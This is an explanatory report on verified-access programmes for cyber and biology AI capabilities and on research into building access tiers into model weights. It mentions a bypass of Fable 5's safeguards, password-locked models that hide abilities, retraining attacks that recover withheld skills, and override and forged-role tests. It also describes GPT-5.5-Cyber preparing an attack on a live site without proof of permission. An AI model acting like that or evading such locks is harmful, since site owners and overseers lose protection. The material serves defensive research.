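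Structured access mainly aims to keep dangerous capabilities from the wrong people. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that it should also help defenders. In 2025 they coined the term "differential access" for a strategy of shaping access to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. Under this strategy, developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the riskiest by default to all but a few defenders. Those defenders get access because a total ban would leave them weaker against attackers who get similar tools elsewhere.

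Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but Ee and Kraprayoon expect it to be short. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about eight months behind the best restricted ones. Models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, since each fix needs testing before it is installed on a working system. If defenders spend those eight months only finding flaws, most of the flaws will still be unfixed when attackers get comparable models.

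### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes how a filter interrupted his work as a security specialist whom Anthropic had not verified. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in September when the filter classed his session as cyber-related. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through its answer and an older model took over. Van de Meer applied for verification the same day. The filters check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's messages, so text the user never wrote can trigger them.

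Such interruptions are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that conservative safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Reviewing code and patching known flaws should still work without verification. A specialist needs one of the three tiers that Anthropic introduced on 6 October 2026 for anything closer to an attack. The details below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

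| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

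Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Requests with stated malicious intent are also forbidden, whoever sends them. Verification loosens only the cyber filters, so a penetration tester, who tries to break into systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses, gets no extra help with virology.

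#### What applicants have to prove

An individual shows a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Red Team Access also requires outside evidence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply evidence such as a client reference from the past 12 months. A company's internal team must document the company's security programme, name its lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

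Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. The applicant has to list the work it can't do in the tier below. Operating a power grid doesn't qualify an organisation by itself, since most people defending a grid never need to attack it.

These checks are better evidence of competence and reputation than of intent. They help with consent, because a named organisation has promised to test only where it has permission. But the promise covers tests that Anthropic does not know about, and a certified tester can break it.

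#### Protecting the accounts

A verified account is worth stealing, and a tier with more users gives thieves more chances. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance of takeover in a year (an invented figure), and that takeovers are independent. The chance of at least one among *n* accounts is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This gives about 12% for 25 users, 31% for 75 and 99% for 1,000. The caps on the two upper tiers therefore reduce the risk considerably, even if they don't make any one account safer.

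Anthropic also requires API keys in Defense Access to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use an account, and anyone who copies the key can use the account too. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random point in its life can use it for three and a half days on average, while a permanent key works until someone notices the theft.

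From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that each program prove its identity with a short-lived credential from the platform it runs on. Users will also need phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine site. The upper tiers already require this kind of login, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks on staff. Their applicants must attest that they replace keys every seven days, although Anthropic's developer console already requires them to turn keys off. In all tiers, Anthropic asks organisations to attest to these controls, which is a weaker check than inspecting them.

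#### Who inside the organisation gets the access

On most products for organisations, approved access takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to a workspace in the developer console or to a role in Claude Enterprise. Anthropic advises customers with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace or role and to give most employees none of them. In the console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the cap, so a company has good reason to limit how many it appoints. If the total exceeds the cap, all workspaces lose the access until someone removes the excess.

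The Team plan departs from least privilege because it can't vary access by user. A company's accountant gets the same loosened filters as its security analyst. Anthropic limits the risk by offering Team customers only Defense Access.

A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for its customers. It can apply to offer a managed service, in which its own staff operate Claude, check the results and hand over a finished report. The customer never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products if customers can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write to it freely. Without this restriction, the firm's chatbot could become a confused deputy, using the firm's access on behalf of any stranger who wrote to it. The restriction also means that a small company with no security staff has to pay someone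 else to use the model for it.

### How OpenAI loosens its limits

OpenAI launched its own programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also gave customers in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model with additional training for security work.

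The programme loosens limits in two ways, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes for its May models. Most verified defenders used the ordinary GPT-5.5 with classifiers that blocked less. A smaller group passed stronger checks and used GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more capable. The provider can reverse the first kind of loosening by changing a setting. The second requires it to guard another set of weights, and anyone who stole them would have a model already trained to refuse less.

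OpenAI published an example of how the levels differ, using a flaw in a common web framework that its developers had already announced.

| Request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a working demonstration of the flaw | Declines and offers tools to detect the flaw | Writes it, with a test server to run it on | Not shown |
| Run it against a named live website | Not shown | Declines and offers a plan for checking systems the user owns | Prepares the attack and tests it on a local server |

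In the first row, an unverified defender loses the demonstration, which lets a company check that its repair works. A detection tool is only a partial substitute. The second row is more troubling because the published request doesn't say who owns the website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack without any proof of permission in the text, so the site owner's protection depended on how well OpenAI vetted the user and monitored them afterwards. OpenAI wrote in the same post that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

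*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the November successor as a version of GPT-6 Astra built "to keep vulnerability research in scope". If it does so reliably, it will close some of this gap, but someone still has to tell the model what is in scope.

The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's current overview. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approved users can turn on reduced refusals for a single request. When a developer using GPT-6.1 Terra through the API leaves out the relevant setting, OpenAI applies its standard safeguards, which is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

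### Biology and the newest models

OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, to customers it has approved. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the one for cyber security.

Providers have less evidence for verifying users in biology than in cyber security. The owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it, and the provider can ask for proof. Nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect, so the provider has to rely on the researcher's institution and stated purpose. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models refuse biological requests, lists the difficulties as shared credentials, faked identities, uneven oversight between institutions, and the problem of verifying intent. It recommends keeping some restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. Under this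 recommendation, a verified vaccine developer working on one of them would still have some requests refused.

Restricting one company's model also achieves less if similar tools are free elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. But many such tools are useful only to people with training, whereas a chatbot can guide a novice. The survey is therefore a stronger argument against restricting experts than against restricting the public.

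Some tiers differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted customers, and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This suggests that the safeguards hinder most scientists very little, though a gap of under a point on a mixed test could hide a large one in virology. Anthropic's comparison gives cyber security scores only for Mythos, so it doesn't show how much Fable's safeguards hinder unverified defenders.

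For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute disabled the safeguards on the two OpenAI models and had them attack a simulated company network. Both broke in, although the network had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. The results don't apply to the public versions, but they help explain why OpenAI asks for more than an email address before relaxing the filters.

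### How selective release grew in 2026

In early 2026 the usual practice was still to release a new model to everyone with the same filters. That changed on 7 April, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project let selected companies use the unreleased Claude Mythos to prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). A week later, OpenAI expanded access to its cyber tools for verified users. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reports that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to reach as many defenders as it could verify.

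Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, and that to its knowledge no AI developer had them yet. Later that month it released Fable 5 to the public with filters and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

The US government then became directly involved in deciding who could use the strongest models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.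 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after honest users had lost access for 19 days because of a flaw that most of them would never have exploited. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" after government approval. An approved foreign defender could therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, so building a security operation around one American model is risky.

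Companies have also delayed releases themselves. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra for triggering safety protocols, then released it about a month later, in September. By 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

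### Who chooses the defenders

Private companies now decide which hospitals, banks and ministries get the best defensive tools. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that companies make these decisions without a full view of the threats because they lack governments' classified intelligence. Glasswing's launch partners were mainly large technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved.

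OpenAI wrote in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed objective criteria and identity checks, with more automation over time. A source told Axios that government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial ones (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). Anthropic began Glasswing with partners it had chosen, but has since moved in the same direction as OpenAI by publishing what evidence it wants from applicants.

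Published criteria are fairer than a list of invited partners, but the company still writes and applies them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company reviews the new application. Giving the government a larger role would bring in the missing intelligence, but as the events of June showed, it could also make access depend on nationality and politics. An independent appeals body would address the complaint more directly than changing who grants access.

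### Small teams and foreign defenders

Ee and Kraprayoon found that Glasswing's first members were heavily weighted towards large US firms. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven* adds, based on reporting by Rest of World, that most governments and central banks had no access to Mythos. Organisations outside the programme may even become easier targets if attackers move on from those that have fixed their flaws.

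Access has since widened. The June expansion covered more than fifteen countries and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), included companies in power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers.

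Some legitimate users still don't get the access they need. A freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, although their job is to break into systems with permission. A new testing firm without an accreditation or a published finding has to wait until it is a year old. Foreign organisations can apply for Specialized Access, but the US government helps decide who gets it, and a company that tests another country's power grid may not want to describe its work to a foreign government.

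Many of the weakest defenders would gain little from Mythos even if they were eligible and access were free. Ee and Kraprayoon point to hospitals, utilities and ports that have old equipment and too few security staff to supervise a new tool. They propose a government-backed effort to decide who needs help first, turn models into tools those organisations can run, and send engineers to install them.

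### The cost in privacy

Ordinary users can often get an answer from a model without proving their identity, but verified defenders give up that anonymity and a good deal of confidentiality. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in return for fewer filters.

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme except some organisations, and the default period for Mythos is 30 days. The programme also requires by default that people can review conversations flagged by automated checks. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers. It was most concerned about customers using its models through other companies' platforms, where it had less information about who they were and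 what they were doing.

Conversation logs matter more here than in most uses of a chatbot. A red team's conversations may describe how to break into a bank through a flaw that the bank has not yet fixed, so a stolen log could be as useful to an attacker as access to the model. But there are also strong reasons to keep logs. A provider that relaxes its filters has fewer ways to stop an attack as it happens, and monitoring across conversations requires a record of earlier ones.

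Anthropic is developing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control and automated monitoring would run there. Meanwhile, organisations already exempt from data retention can use the programme's models internally without data retention. Neither option seems likely to help independent researchers, who have to hand over a passport and a month of conversations. They are also the most likely to have a reason to stay anonymous, for example after reporting flaws to a company that threatens to sue.

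### Shared accounts and dishonest applicants

Short-lived credentials protect against thieves but do little against an approved user who lends out the account or sells the model's answers. The campaigns to copy Claude used resellers in this way. They also abused accounts meant for education and security research, so some applicants will lie about who they are.

Careful vetting can't remove this risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 10,000 applicants mean harm, and that the check rejects 90% of those 50 and 5% of the honest applicants. Five people who mean harm would still get access, and about 500 honest applicants would be turned away.

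| | Apply | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Honest | 9,950 | about 500 | about 9,450 |

Only about one in 1,900 of those admitted is dishonest, but each of these five people now has a strong model with weaker filters, and about 500 honest applicants have been turned away. A stricter check would exclude some of the five but also turn away more honest people, often those with unusual careers or little paperwork. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse and that they have to work together with its other safeguards.

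The tiers keep the five from getting everything. Someone who lies to get Defense Access still faces filters on writing attack tools, and has to produce much better evidence to reach a higher tier. Monitoring is also easier when the provider knows what each customer said they would do. If a firm that applied to analyse malware starts probing a foreign railway's computer systems, the mismatch is a useful warning, even if each request would look acceptable coming from a red team.

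### Evidence of benefit and misuse

The companies have published much more about what approved defenders have found than about misuse by approved users. Anthropic's help page gives the grounds for removing someone from the programme but not how often it has done so, and OpenAI's April and May posts don't give a figure either. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether misuse by verified users is rare or whether the providers mostly miss it. The providers could publish the number of accounts suspended in each tier, and the reasons, with little effort and without identifying anyone.

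The reported benefits are large. By June, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to CyberScoop. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey.

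Partners might have found some of these flaws with the tools they already had, and the survey has no comparison group to show how many. The count also includes flaws that nobody has repaired yet. OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical or high-severity flaws. That figure is smaller, but counting repairs comes closer to measuring safety. It isn't evidence for verification in particular, since OpenAI also offers the tool outside its permissive tier.

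When Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing's many discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It has begun offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. This is close to what Ee and Kraprayoon recommended in June, and it takes far more work per defender than approving an application for access.

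## Building access tiers into the model's weights

Claude Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, so anyone who gets past Fable's filters can reach abilities meant for vetted customers. Several research groups have therefore tried to build the tiers into the weights, so that an ordinary user's request runs on a model without the restricted ability.

The most dependable way to build access tiers into a model's weights is to train a separate model for each tier on filtered data. For a tier without virology, a provider removes virology papers from the training text and trains a model from scratch. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, treat this as the gold standard, because a model never trained on the papers is hard to coax or retrain into using their contents. Unlearning takes less compute because it alters a finished model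 to suppress a subject, but retraining on a few examples can quickly bring the subject back.

Filtering is too expensive to repeat for every tier because each capability profile (the set of capabilities switched on in one configuration of a model) needs its own training run. Four sensitive subjects that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 profiles. If a training run cost $100 million (an invented figure), all 16 would cost $1.6 billion, and the provider would have to keep 16 models running, some for very few customers.

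### Passwords in the prompt

Early attempts to fit two tiers into one model used a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made locked models to test methods of bringing out hidden abilities. They trained a model to imitate a stronger model's answers if the prompt began and ended with "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and a weaker model's answers otherwise. Most of the locked examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that other odd sentences would not unlock the model.

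*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to access control. It gives qualified users a "SUDO key" that unlocks knowledge the model withholds from everyone else.

Locking a model's ability behind a password in the prompt is weak protection, because the ability stays in the weights and the password is ordinary text. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that an attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need the password, since a few example answers are enough to recover the locked ability. Users can also share the password. On a provider's own servers, ordinary software can check a login before the request reaches the model, which is more reliable than teaching the model to recognise a password.

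### GRAM: a module for each sensitive subject

Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the company AE Studio, tried to get the effect of many filtered models from one training run. They call their method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer includes a block of weights called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core MLP in every layer and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. In the tests on real text, it worked like this:

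1. The developers label the training text by subject. Nearly all of it is general, and the rest belongs to a sensitive subject such as virology.
2. When the model processes a virology paper, the core and the virology module both run, and the layer adds their outputs together.
3. The training software calculates how to change the weights so that the model predicts the paper better. It always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only half of the time.
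4. When the model processes general text, the software always updates the core. A fifth of the time, a randomly chosen module also runs and gets updated, which teaches the core to work with modules on or off.
5. After training, the provider chooses which modules run for each request. A user without access to virology gets the core with that module switched off.

Step 3 is called gradient routing, after the gradients the software uses to calculate its changes. It can waste a lot of training if done badly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. By the end of training, an early version predicted text only about as well as a loosely filtered model did a fifth of the way through. The paper's own version did better.

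### Measuring what is left

Roland and colleagues needed a measure of how much of a subject remains when its module is off. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how well it predicts each subject as training proceeds. They then compare any other model with that record:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to do equally well ÷ training it needed to reach its own final level

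Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary one did at step 60,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the user may access and as low as possible for the others.

A ratio of 0.6 is useful when compared with a filtered model's ratio, but it doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of its skill in virology. Even a model that was never trained on a virology paper scores far above zero, because such papers are mostly ordinary scientific English, which any good model predicts fairly well.

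The first experiment used about two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, represented sensitive subjects. The researchers trained small models with 26 million parameters (weights), then briefly retrained them on the withheld topics to see how much of their ability on those topics returned.

| Method | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after retraining |
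|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering in every column, while unlearning came undone. On the other 44 topics, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering 0.96.

In one sample, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside his home. In GRAM's continuation, he finds a small glowing alien if the alien module is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields if it is off.

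The next test used an 800-million-parameter model and subjects closer to the real concern: virology, cyber security, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject made up only 0.25% of the training text. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on both permitted and withheld subjects, and it used a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

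A simpler method did nearly as well. It trains the core on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. But the adapters interfered with one another, and with all four switched on, the model got worse at every subject. GRAM's performance held steady with all its modules on. Adapters may be good enough for a provider whose customers each need one sensitive subject, but GRAM is better for a customer who needs several, such as a government laboratory working on both viruses and computer security.

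### Larger models and a small retraining budget

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and trained the larger models on more text. They allowed only virology and withheld the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods withheld more as the models grew.

The researchers suggest that this trend occurs because a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can learn from general text. A larger model also learns a good deal that is specific to the subject, which general text can't supply. If this explanation is right, separation should be cleaner in the large models, where it matters most. But the researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. They also changed how they combined updates at 5 billion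 parameters, which made GRAM's virology score higher than they had intended.

To test whether the models could relearn withheld subjects, the researchers retrained each model on 512 passages from each withheld subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this retraining roughly as well as filtering did, but the test was fairly mild. The researchers expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model.

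The budget also stayed at half a million tokens as the models grew. That is about a fifth of what the smallest model had seen on each subject, but only 0.2% of what the largest had seen. The test's setup therefore partly explains the larger models' greater resistance.

### Missing labels and shared knowledge

Both GRAM and filtering depend on labels, and nobody can label a whole training set perfectly. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half of them from the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering has to treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the filtered model still learns virology. The filtered model's compute ratio on withheld subjects was 0.85, and the adapters did no better, while GRAM's ratio was 0.60.

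GRAM handles unlabelled text by running and updating the core and all the modules together. The researchers think that a module already specialised by labelled virology papers absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled ones, but they haven't confirmed this. For this test, they made the modules smaller and removed labels, but didn't make any labels wrong. If someone labels a virology paper as general text, the core will learn from it, as would a model trained on filtered data.

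Knowledge that several subjects share is a harder problem. In the story experiment, the researchers varied how often text on the four sensitive topics could update the core.

| Updates to the core from sensitive text | General topics | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

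Strict separation made the model worse at everything, so keeping a sensitive subject from some users would also give a worse model to people who never ask about it. With loose separation, the model had almost all of its ability on the withheld topics after a little retraining. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible for subjects that overlap heavily.

A module is also cruder than a written policy. Papers on vaccines and papers on growing dangerous viruses go into the same virology module, so a student without access loses help with both. A filter might be able to tell the two apart. A provider could divide virology into several modules, but someone would then have to label the papers that finely.

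The student might not notice the loss. The story about Samuel's robots is fluent, and a model without its virology module could answer a question about a vaccine just as fluently and be wrong. An application using such a model should therefore list the subjects that are switched off.

### Nested networks: one model with a privilege setting

GRAM requires training a model from the beginning. The method that Rauba and colleagues propose, Nested Least-Privilege Networks, adapts an existing one. It has three parts:

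- Signals are whatever the system knows about a request, such as its wording or the user's role.
- A rule turns the signals into a privilege setting, *g*.
- An enforcement step limits the model's internal computation to what *g* allows.

Enforcement works on the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*. This product is a sum of components, each made from one column of *B* and the matching row of *A*. At setting *g*, the model uses only the first *g* components:

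W(g) = B_g A_g

Here B_g is the first *g* columns of *B*, and A_g is the first *g* rows of *A*. In a tiny example, let *B* have the columns (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let *A* have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The full matrix is then the sum of two components:

```
component 1     component 2        W(2)

 | 2  0 |        | 0  0 |        | 2  0 |
 | 1  0 |   +    | 0  3 |   =    | 1  3 |
```

At *g* = 1, only the first component is left.

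| Input | Output at *g* = 2 | Output at *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |

At the lower setting, the second input number has no effect, and every output is a multiple of (2, 1), whatever the prompt. Raising *g* back to 2 restores the original matrix exactly, so one copy of the model can serve different users at different settings.

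Cutting an ordinary model's matrices in this way ruins the model, because it was trained with every component present. Rauba and colleagues therefore train the model further, optimizing it at each step both at full privilege and at one randomly chosen lower setting.

The experiments tested Pythia-1B, a small open model, on puzzles such as whether one string of letters contains another. After deep cuts, the model could still solve easy puzzles but not hard ones. The experiments then compared rules for choosing *g*, averaging the results over three accuracy targets.

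| Rule for the letter puzzle | Accuracy | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Always full privilege | 100% | 2,048 |
| One fixed setting that met the target in advance | 92% | 597 |
| Start low and raise *g* while the model is uncertain | 89% | 291 |
| Always the lowest setting | 76% | 128 |

Starting with low privilege reduced privilege use the most, with a small loss of accuracy, but required running the model several times on difficult puzzles. This rule gives more privilege to harder questions regardless of who asks them, so it doesn't control access. A question about making a weapon may well be hard, for example. A provider would also need a ceiling that depends on the user's tier. The framework allows for one, but the experiments set privilege based only on the prompt.

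Turning off a particular subject is closer to what a provider needs. Rauba and colleagues searched for combinations of cuts to Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small open model, that would lower its scores on chemistry questions, or on chemistry and biology together. They report finding combinations that did this without lowering scores on the other subjects they measured.

They also warn that adaptive prompting or further training may recover a suppressed ability, and that providers could misuse the same control for hidden censorship or discriminatory access tiers. They recommend pairing the control with transparency and monitoring.

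### A stricter test of the nested method

A search over many possible cuts may find one that happens to spoil the particular questions used in the search. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) checked for this by searching with half of the test questions and keeping the other half for a single final measurement. Vanagas had also worked on the original study. The new study used Qwen3-1.7B, with ten settings for each of 84 matrices, or 10⁸⁴ possible configurations.

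On the unseen half of the questions, the suppression shrank by half or more. The chosen cuts also did more damage to neighbouring subjects, such as college biology, than the search had suggested. In cyber security, no usable cut met the researchers' limit of making the model at most 10% worse, on a standard measure, at predicting ordinary text. The best candidate just over the limit suppressed nothing on the unseen questions.

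Vanagas and colleagues also tried combining restrictions, as a provider would for a school that should have neither biology nor chemistry help. Adding a second restriction generally left the first as strong or made it stronger. The harm to performance on permitted subjects was less predictable. To use invented figures, if the right answer scores 3 points above the next best and each restriction reduces that lead by 2, the model still answers correctly under either restriction alone but gets the answer wrong under both. With one pair of restrictions, the model wrongly answered 3 of the 92 questions on neighbouring subjects that it had answered correctly under each restriction separately. A provider therefore has to test every combination of restrictions it sells.

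### Tiered Language Models: a secret key for published weights

If a company publishes a nested model's weights, anyone who downloads them can set *g* to the maximum. El Feghali and colleagues, mainly at Mila and McGill University in Canada, designed Tiered Language Models for this situation. Everyone gets the same weights, and authorised users also get a secret key.

The key is a list of swaps affecting about 5% of the parameters. Some swaps exchange attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier words, between two layers. Others exchange single neurons in the MLPs. No number changes its value, but the rearranged model computes something different. Nobody can add such a key to a finished model, because random swaps would wreck it, so training has to prepare for the key in two stages:

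1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The 5% that the key moves learns only from the keyed arrangement, and the rest learns from both. The public arrangement therefore comes to rely mostly on the parameters that never move.
2. The developers freeze those parameters and train the movable 5% on private data, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in the public arrangement's predictions.

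El Feghali and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. A 650-million-parameter model trained on English learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while its public arrangement made no progress. In a separate instruction-following test, the keyed arrangement's score rose from about 50% to over 85%, and the public one's fell to about 15%. A 180-million-parameter model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and reproduced none without it.

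To attack the lock, the researchers retrained the public arrangement on half of the biographies. It learned those but got none of the other half right, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any biographies did no worse. Someone with part of the key could unlock almost nothing until they had more than 90% of it.

These results are encouraging for protecting secrets, but they are weaker evidence for restricting skills. The invented biographies are unrelated, so learning 200 of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. By contrast, an attacker can teach the public model virology from published papers, whether or not the weights hold a hidden copy of that knowledge. The key is therefore better suited to protecting a company's confidential facts than to keeping a well-documented science away from someone with the money to retrain the model.

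Stronger attacks might also break the key. The movable parameters have slightly unusual sizes after private training, and a simple detector could partly identify them, though not how the key rearranges them. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security.

### Comparing the three methods

| | GRAM | Nested networks | Tiered Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | About one ordinary run, for any number of profiles | Further training of an existing model, then a search for each profile | One new run, with as little as 5% extra computing for the key |
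| Leakage in tests | Close to filtered data | Suppression much weaker on unseen questions | No biographies recovered without most of the key |
| Who holds the control | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever has the key |
| Can the weights be published? | Yes, after deleting the sensitive modules | Not if the restrictions have to hold | Yes, all of them, if the key stays secret |

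GRAM has the best evidence for a provider that runs its own model and wants to offer several tiers. Its modules also suit a provider that gives verified customers access it can later withdraw. Access to a published Tiered Language Model can't be withdrawn, because customers keep both the weights and the key. The key for the 650-million-parameter model is only about 13 kilobytes, so it is easy to distribute but also easy to leak. If all customers in a tier share a key, the provider can't tell from a leaked copy which of them was responsible.

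A provider's control over access depends on the software that operates the switch. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) built a strict switch for models that already run only a few of their many modules, called experts, on each token. They froze an existing model and added private experts trained to use tools. Ordinary software reads the user's authorisation and removes either the private or the public experts from the layers with these additions before the model chooses among them. Missing or garbled authorisation counts as a denial. In tests that included forged roles and instructions to override the rules, no private expert ran in any of the 96 events that called for denial.

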